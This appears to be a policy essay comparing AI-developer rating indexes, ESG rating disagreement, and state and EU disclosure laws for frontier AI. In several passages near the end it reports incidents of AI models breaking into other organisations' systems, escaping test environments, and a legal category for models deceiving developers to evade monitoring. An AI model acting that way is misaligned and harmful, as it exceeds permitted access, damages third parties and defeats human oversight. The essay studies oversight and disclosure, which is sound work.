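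Estimating these rates requires knowing how the silent developers' models perform. Outside testers can measure this for any model they can access, whether or not its developer has published a result. By listing disclosed and undisclosed results side by side, they would give readers the same kind of information that improved guesses in the laboratory game.

*No news is good news* argues that a firm's silence can even be a good sign when the firm risks lawsuits for withholding bad news. Similarly, if a law requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and regulators can detect violations, the absence of a report is mildly reassuring. A missing voluntary test score offers no such reassurance, because the developer is free to withhold it.

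## How indexes grade AI developers and why they disagree

Organisations that rank AI developers give each company one overall score or grade. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores how much companies disclose. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades how responsibly companies behave. IBM came first in the Transparency Index in December 2025, while Anthropic came first in the Safety Index in July 2026, which doesn't cover IBM.

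### How the Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can build other products on. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies that make such models and has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as training data, human labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its design, tests, safeguards and release.
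- 36 concern its use, such as who uses it, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report that addressed every indicator. Seven agreed. The researchers used public sources to write reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, that they considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, got no score. One company declined because it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

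For the six reports they wrote themselves, the researchers also had an AI agent search the same sources. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, and for an average of 8 it missed material that they had found. People still had to check its results, because some of the text it returned only looked relevant.

Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4 percent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. Next, every company saw its draft scores and could object or add information. Companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 answers, and the final scores averaged 9.7 points higher than the drafts.

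The total is the number of points. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. The average was 40.7. (The paper also gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit the average.)

A high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, because companies earn points for disclosing facts, whether those facts are good or bad. A company can even earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it. Only ten indicators fall under risks and model safeguards, so a company that failed all ten could still score 90. Releasing a model's weights also earns a point, although anyone who downloads them can try to train the safeguards away. IBM's score of 95 means that customers can find out a great deal about its model. That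 model cost about $10 million to build, which is little by the standards of leading developers, so it may pose little severe risk regardless of what IBM discloses.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is not like for like

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse, but three other things changed at the same time:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
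|---|---|---|
| Indicators | The original 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted from old ones, 9 unchanged |
| Companies scored | 14 | 13, including four for the first time |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 14 | 7 |

Many of the indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

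The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5 points and pulled the overall average down. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Their average fell by about 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average, and the stricter indicators could account for some or all of that 6-point fall.

That smaller average still combines large gains and losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. Mistral's fall is especially hard to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024, while the researchers wrote the 2025 one.

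The best evidence of a real decline in transparency comes from facts that a company disclosed one year and withheld the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither gave the equivalent information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These cases show that some companies have become more secretive, but they don't show how much the industry as a whole has changed.

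Using the old and new indicators together for one year would have removed most of this uncertainty, as with replaced benchmarks. The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, is also hard to interpret. The indicators stayed the same, but the researchers gathered all the information themselves in 2023, whereas in 2024 companies wrote their own reports and could add facts they had never published.

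### How the Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies for its summer 2026 edition, mainly because they had built some of the most capable models. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The edition has 37 indicators in six domains.

Staff collected evidence from company documents, news reports, lawsuits and outside safety benchmarks, so it includes conduct that companies would not choose to disclose. They also sent each of the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's announcement that it had built its first Critical model.

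Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew well. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
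|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
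| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute's tables give OpenAI a C, but one passage gives it a C+. The C must be right, because the institute evidently rounds scores down. It gave Anthropic's score of 2.66 a C+, which starts at 2.3, even though 2.66 is closer to a B-.

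Small gaps in these scores mean little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one raised a company's grade from F to D, the company's overall score would rise by 0.03, three times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute publishes no margin of error and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Companies can add information through the survey, but the published method has no stage at which they can contest a grade. This protects the reviewers from lobbying, but it also gives nobody outside the institute a formal chance to correct mistakes before publication. The Transparency Index researchers, by contrast, changed nearly ten points per company after companies responded.

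### Why ratings of the same company differ

Investors have faced conflicting grades for much longer. Rating firms score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as pollution, treatment of workers and corruption. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these firms' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement. Credit ratings, which measure the chance that a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99.

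With disagreement this large, a company in the top tenth of one firm's ratings could be below average in another's, so investors could not tell a leader from an ordinary performer.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the firms' indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and lobbying. They estimated how heavily each firm weighted each category by finding the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. They could then divide the disagreement between each pair of firms into three parts:

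| Cause | What it means | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Both firms cover a topic but measure it differently | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, the other by court cases | 56 percent |
| Scope | One firm covers a topic that the other leaves out | Only one counts lobbying | 38 percent |
| Weight | Both measure a topic alike but give it different importance | Labour practices count for more in one rating | 6 percent |

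The rating firms differed even in how they measured facts that anyone can look up. Their scores for whether a company's chief executive and chair were different people correlated at only 0.59. Part of the reason may be a halo effect, in which a rating firm that thinks well of a company scores it generously on everything. Among scores for the same company in the same category, the identity of the rating firm explained a further 15 percent of the variation.

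The exact shares depend on the method. When Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement in another way, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight remained a minor cause. The shares are also averages, and they vary widely between pairs of ratings. Scope accounted for 81 percent of the disagreement between two ratings from the same provider, MSCI, presumably because the two used much of the same data to cover different topics.

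### Scope, measurement and weight in the AI indexes

Eight companies appear in both AI indexes:

| Company | Place in the Transparency Index | Place in the Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 7 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 |

The two indexes rank the eight companies they both grade in a similar order. The rank correlation is about 0.79, although eight companies are too few for a precise figure. The indexes appear to disagree about who is best mainly because the Safety Index doesn't include the three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

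DeepSeek's standing differs the most between the two indexes, mostly because they cover different topics. In the Transparency Index, it earned 75 percent of the points for basic information about its model and 44 percent of those for computing power, the third-best result. The Safety Index has no indicators on either topic. On risks and safeguards, which both indexes cover, DeepSeek earned only 20 percent of the transparency points, and the safety reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment. The Transparency Index's scope hurts Anthropic, which earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources behind its model.

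The Safety Index also covers matters the Transparency Index leaves out, such as military use and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who opposes such a ban would not agree that endorsing it makes a company safer. A reader who uses either index therefore accepts its organisers' view of what a responsible company does.

The indexes measure topics differently even where they overlap. In the Transparency Index, a company earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, and seven did. The safety reviewers assessed the quality of such thresholds and criticised several companies for leaving them vague. A company can also earn a transparency point by publishing a policy that protects whistleblowers. The safety reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable in quality but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent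 in other ways.

The two indexes also use evidence from different dates, with most of the Transparency Index's evidence coming from mid-2025. But they disagreed about xAI and DeepSeek even then. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, xAI came fourth of seven and DeepSeek came last. In the 2025 Transparency Index, xAI tied for last and DeepSeek scored well above it. The indexes may have disagreed because xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025 but did not write a transparency report.

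Berg and colleagues measured how much each cause contributes to the disagreement between ESG ratings, but nobody has done this for AI indexes. Researchers would struggle to do it with so few companies and no access to the reviewers' individual grades. Differences in scope probably explain more of the disagreement between AI indexes than the average of 38 percent found for ESG ratings, because the organisers set out to measure different things.

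A halo effect is also possible. Anthropic led five of the Safety Index's six domains, and OpenAI led the other, risk assessment. Anthropic may be consistently better, or reviewers who admire its research may have graded its governance generously. Only someone with access to the confidential grades could tell which. Narrow yes-or-no questions, like those in the Transparency Index, leave less room for general impressions. Anthropic's results on that index ranged from 0 percent on computing power to 100 percent on its usage policy.

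### The same facts with different weights

Weights can reverse a ranking without any dispute about the facts. The Transparency Index's published results for Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and OpenAI show how:

| Topic | Indicators | Writer's points | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to build the model | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Risks | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Model safeguards | 5 | 2 | 4 |

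If every indicator counts equally, Writer has 13 of the 19 points (68 percent) and OpenAI has 7 (37 percent). Now suppose that a reader cares mostly about safety and gives computing power 20 percent of the weight, risks 40 percent and safeguards 40 percent:

- Writer scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 percent.
- OpenAI scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 56 percent.

OpenAI now leads. With risks and safeguards weighted equally, it does so whenever computing power carries less than about 23 percent of the weight.

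An index that counts every indicator equally gives more weight to topics with more indicators. Computing power has nearly as many indicators as risks and safeguards combined, so it makes up 47 percent of this three-topic score. If the organisers had split the risk questions into more indicators, OpenAI would have scored higher without disclosing anything new.

The Safety Index also has hidden weights. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, but each reviewer chooses how to weight the indicators within it, so readers can't work out what any single indicator contributed. Even if reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, one on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing, because existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten.

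In the ESG research, weights caused only 6 percent of the disagreement, which suggests that such reversals are less common than this example might imply. Writer and OpenAI change places because their strengths are so different. A company that does well on nearly everything, as IBM does in the Transparency Index, will stay near the top under almost any weights. If organisers publish the result for every indicator, readers can check this by applying their own weights.

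### Effort, gaming and new disclosures

The seven companies that wrote their own transparency reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Companies that write their own reports can add facts that outsiders could not have found, such as how their teams are organised. For 59 percent of the indicators on resources, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point.

But companies that write reports may also be more open in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something plainly public, such as released code, so that writing a report wouldn't itself raise a company's score. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these points on average, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned the same two points, so the averages on the remaining four indicators were 2.6 and 1.5. General openness seems to explain a good part of the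 gap, though four indicators and 13 companies are too few to show exactly how much.

In the Safety Index, the five companies that answered the survey also hold the top five places, and answering it is one of the indicators. When xAI failed to respond in 2026 for the first time since the first edition, it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing response can't fully explain the drop, since reviewers also cited serious gaps in xAI's safety tests and reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

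Effort of this kind can help outside researchers. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples that the transparency researchers supplied, which makes them easier to compare. The effort becomes gaming when a company improves its score without giving outsiders anything useful or changing what it does. For example, a company can easily publish a whistleblower policy while punishing people who speak up. Checks on a company's record are harder to game, so the safety reviewers' use of news reports and lawsuits is a strength.

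The Future of Life Institute also advises companies on how to raise their grades "with relatively modest effort", but some of its advice would take far more effort than that. It wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. A company that raised its grade by following this advice would have changed how it makes decisions as well as what it publishes.

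Companies can game a fixed set of indicators more easily because they learn exactly what earns points. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standard ESG ratings partly for this reason, arguing that they would "set in stone an imperfect measure". But when organisers keep changing the indicators, as in the 2025 Transparency Index, it is hard to see whether companies improve. The safety reviewers' set was steadier, with 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition. Organisers could also keep a fixed core of indicators for measuring trends, change the rest, and report the two scores separately.

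Indexes are useful even when their rankings are imperfect, because they also get companies to publish more. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 disclosed some. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer roughly half of their points. Companies published this information in reports they wrote for the index, so it is hard to attribute the disclosures to anything else.

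The new disclosures varied in value. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Other disclosures were less useful, such as several companies' clarification that they did not use human labour to create training data. The researchers later decided that some of the old indicators had rewarded answers of little use.

Companies may lose interest as an index becomes familiar or more demanding. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Refusing can also let a company avoid being scored. Microsoft declined and got no score, while Anthropic did not write a report but got a public score anyway. Companies would have less reason to refuse if the researchers listed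 every company they had contacted and scored the public documents of those that refused.

The Safety Index's organisers hope to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", but there is less evidence that they have done so. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 a year later, even though the company withdrew its promise in between. Either the withdrawal had little effect on its score or improvements elsewhere made up for it. A company that watches only its overall grade would feel almost no pressure to restore such a promise.

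*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025) recommends standardising what companies disclose while leaving rating firms free to interpret it. The same approach would suit AI. Reviewers would still disagree about how much a whistleblower policy matters compared with a virology test, but they would start from the same facts and could spend less time searching for them and more time judging them. An index can't standardise disclosure alone, because companies are free to ignore its questions.

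## What the law requires developers to disclose

Unlike an index's questions, legal disclosure duties can be enforced with fines. California's SB 53 has applied to AI developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect in January 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Under all four, leading developers have to write a safety policy, report on each new model and tell a regulator about serious incidents.

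### Who must report, and to whom

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York and Illinois use the same definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the New York law harmonises directly with existing rules, and the law firm Latham & Watkins says the Illinois law is largely modelled on the other two.

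Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore normally need a risk report in Europe but not in any of the three states.

The main duties below come from SB 53, the final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU AI Act and its Code.

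| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety policies and audits | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Developers | Those above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for large ones | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Companies that sign, with safety duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
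| Public documents | Safety policy and a transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Summaries of the safety policy and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For the regulator only | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full safety policy, full model reports and incident reports |
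| Safety content | Ten topics in the policy and four summaries in the model report | Same, with the policy "in detail" | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form | A longer list, including test results with random samples |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties, with the reason stated | Same | Same | From public summaries, sensitive business information and details that would weaken safeguards |
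| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

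The EU's maximum fines are much higher than the states'. A $1 million state fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU could fine a company with €10 billion in annual revenue up to €300 million. The state penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish a few basic facts about it, but the state laws set no fine if it doesn't.

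In Illinois, the duty to have a safety policy begins a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The clause on model reports has no later start date, so it seems to apply from January 2027, yet it requires developers to summarise risk assessments made under that policy. Most large developers already have a safety policy because California requires one.

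### Required topics without a required format

California's SB 53 and New York's law mainly list topics for developers to cover, although the findings in both call for more uniformity. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's repeat the phrase with "disclosures" in place of "reporting".

In its safety policy, a large developer must describe its approach to ten matters, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer can choose any thresholds, so a policy could comply whether it defines a dangerous model by a test score or by the chief executive's judgment. New York requires companies to describe these matters "in detail", which gives its regulator grounds to object to a very thin policy, but the state doesn't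 specify which details to include.

The transparency report has more exact fields, though most have little to do with safety. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Readers can compare most of these easily. Large developers must add summaries of four further things:

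- their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps taken to follow the safety policy.

A developer can put all this in its system card and keep its own layout. California and Illinois encourage disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but none of the three states requires them, so a developer can leave out most of what STREAM recommends.

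Two developers can comply with the requirement for the second summary, on results, and still mislead anyone who compares their reports. Suppose they give their models the same 100 questions about biological weapons, and the models behave identically, each answering 50 correctly, getting 20 wrong and refusing 30. The first developer assumes its model could have correctly answered the questions it refused, so it reports 80 percent. The second counts refusals as failures and reports 50 percent. A reader would conclude that the first model is far more dangerous.

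Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes how OpenAI made the same choice as the first developer, counting refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. This guards against underestimating a model, and OpenAI disclosed that it scored refusals this way. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A result scored either way would probably qualify for this exemption if the developer explained the scoring.

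Illinois comes closest to a common format, because it requires the four summaries in a machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims". But a developer could comply by putting a page of prose in a computer-readable file, since the law doesn't specify the fields or their labels. Software would then speed up collection of the 80 and 50 percent scores without revealing that they describe the same behaviour. The yearly audits won't solve this either. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, which differ.

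Developers also partly decide how often they report. A company must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and its safety policy must explain how it decides which changes are substantial. If one company counts a change to its filters as substantial and another doesn't, the first will publish more reports, and the second's reports may describe safeguards it has since loosened.

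The laws do help with one part of comparison by defining harm. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. OpenAI's policy sets a far higher threshold for severe harm. The company can keep that threshold for its own decisions, but its legal disclosures must also cover smaller disasters.

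The definition also sets a useful baseline. Information from a model doesn't count if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere, but "elsewhere" excludes other foundation models. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model already gives it, which prevents the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues describe.

### Fuller reports for the EU's regulator

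The EU Code requires more evidence than the state laws do, but most of it goes only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory has to explain why it considers the risk acceptable and describe its tests and safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office should therefore be able to judge tests that the public can't, since none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 met STREAM's criterion for a sample question. GovAI notes that signatories also have to describe how they intend the model to behave.

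The Code contains a fixed form, the Model Documentation Form, but it covers facts such as the model's size, training data and energy use. Like the American states, the EU standardised the descriptive facts and let developers choose how to present the risks. Martino Lena writes that the Code names the steps at which developers owe disclosure but lets developers define what is relevant and how to describe it. Some sections require a justification, for example of the level of risk a developer accepts, but do not define what would be adequate.

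Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself and request corrective measures. The power to evaluate models could matter most for comparison, because one body, the AI Office, could test every developer's model even if the developers' own reports still varied. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

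Developers can decline to sign the Code, but they must still comply with the AI Act. Meta declined, so it has to show its compliance in some other way. A common format in the Code would therefore apply to most leading Western developers, but not all.

### Since the first duties began

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law didn't cover the break-in, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers that gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

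The reason probably lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers only four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

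If a model breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone, the incident fits neither the first category nor the third. It fits the second only if the harm is catastrophic in scale, and the fourth only if the model also deceived its own developer. New York and Illinois adopted the same four categories, so the developer would not have had to report the case to a regulator there either, despite the shorter deadlines.

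The state laws standardise incident reports more than any other disclosure. Each state must set up a way to report an incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. But the reports are exempt from public records laws, and each state will publish only an anonymised, combined account once a year, with California's first due from January 2027. That account may give a total for the industry, but readers won't be able to tell whether one developer had ten incidents and another had none.

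Summaries of risk from internal use are confidential too. Large developers normally send them every three months. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials in several states could then compare developers, but outside researchers still couldn't see the reports.

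Most of this leaves the hard decisions to the officials who carry out the laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describe a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. They treat the level of detail in safety policies as an open choice, and expect California's early decisions to shape how it manages AI risk for years. They also conclude that the state has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports.)

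California may soon set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to the companies. The state published recommendations for this change on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would also expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state's first annual report could leave out most of these incidents under the current definition of a reportable incident.

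These are only recommendations, and they concern developers' conduct more than their reporting. Still, a common safety standard would make reports easier to compare, because each developer would have to show that it met the same requirement instead of one it wrote itself.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations follow the code. Participants all answer the same questions in their own words. The questions fall into seven parts, on subjects such as identifying risks, information security, governance and marking AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers online.

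The questionnaire saves readers much of the searching. Someone who wants to compare how two companies classify risks can read their answers to the same question. A missing answer is also easier to notice than a missing passage in a 200-page system card.

But the answers are mostly free text. A company could answer a question about how it tests for risks by writing that it "conducts extensive red-teaming before release", or by giving the number of testers, their hours and what they found. The questions also concern an organisation's general practices, so readers seldom learn how a particular model performed. The respondents include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but also Japanese telecommunications companies, whose AI products pose different risks.

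The OECD could make the answers far more comparable without changing the topics it asks about. It could, for example, add boxes under the testing question for the number of attempts, the testers' hours and the safeguards active at the time. Companies would still have free text for anything the boxes didn't capture. Participation would still be voluntary, though, so a company that disliked the new boxes could stop taking part.

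### Should the law require a template?

One argument for a legal template is that a law can require all companies to publish at once. Without that requirement, each has a reason to withhold awkward figures, because it can't be sure its rivals will publish theirs. The topics a template would cover are already close to settled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety policies, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three enacted laws. Crowell & Moring mention a voluntary governance framework designed to meet all three. Since large developers have to write about these topics anyway, filling in a common set of fields would add fairly little work.

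Opponents worry mostly about timing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait.

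A law could have entrenched the easier version of the virology test. If a law passed in spring 2025 had required the single-answer form, officials would have missed o3's improvement over o1, and developers would have had to keep running that form until legislators changed the law.

This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against standard fields for describing whatever test a developer chooses. In the example of the two identical models, the law could require developers to report the number of correct answers, incorrect answers and refusals, without naming a test or deciding how to treat refusals. Readers would then see that both models had 50 correct answers, 20 incorrect answers and 30 refusals, and could calculate either percentage. These counts would have been just as useful for the single-answer virology test as for its replacement.

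Even fields like these will become outdated. Reasoning effort hardly mattered before models could spend longer thinking about a question, and a form designed for chatbots would have no field for the length of an agent's task. A regulator can revise a form faster than a legislature can amend a law, so the law should give the regulator that power and perhaps a deadline for reviewing the form.

In the United States, fields that ask for forecasts of harm could also fail in court, as parts of California's climate laws did.

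Martino Lena proposes a less demanding alternative to a template, in which the AI Office would maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where a developer has to make a judgment that science alone can't settle. Developers would state what they decided at each point and on what principle, but the decisions would remain theirs. The AI Office could then see which choices are common, and which developers regularly differ from the rest and why. Lena considers it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for such a fast-moving technology.

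Based on her examples, such a list might cover how to count refusals, how to respond when a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor, and whether to give an outside body access before release. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment as a safeguard. Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, then a few days later committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. All of this was public, so the AI Office could draft a first version of the list without waiting for developers.

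The taxonomy would help readers notice choices that now look like technical details. In the example with two models, they would learn that one developer counts refusals as successes and the other doesn't. But they still couldn't convert 80 percent into 50 percent without knowing how many questions the model refused. The standard fields would let readers correct for such differences, so regulators would do best to adopt both. They would also have to keep the list short. Martino Lena writes that a model's safety depends on dozens of such decisions. If developers had to write a paragraph on each, they could produce another long document that few people read.

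Some regulators could act without new legislation. New York's law lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a registration statement in a form the regulator sets. The listed contents are mostly names, addresses and owners, but the statement must include "all the information required" by the regulator. It is doubtful that this wording covers test results, so New York's separate power to add reporting requirements is a firmer basis for requiring them.

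SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power over what transparency reports contain. They can design the incident form, and the state must review each year whether the definitions of covered models and developers are still suitable. California would probably have to amend the law to require a template for test results. New York could therefore be the first state to introduce one. The largest developers operate nationally, so they would have little reason to prepare a different report for everyone else.

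## Checking whether disclosures are true

A legal template can standardise what developers report, but each developer still supplies the answers, and some will be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, and that the company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had filled in a standard form on 1 August, it would have reported, in good faith, three incidents instead of four.

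Preparing records for METR to review led Anthropic to find the fourth incident, which its earlier search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. In the second stage of that search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. An Anthropic model was therefore checking the conduct of other Anthropic models, which is a good reason for someone outside Anthropic to check too.

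A developer can also be wrong about its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. It then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Readers could not have learned of the gap from a standard form during those months, because the company didn't know about it.

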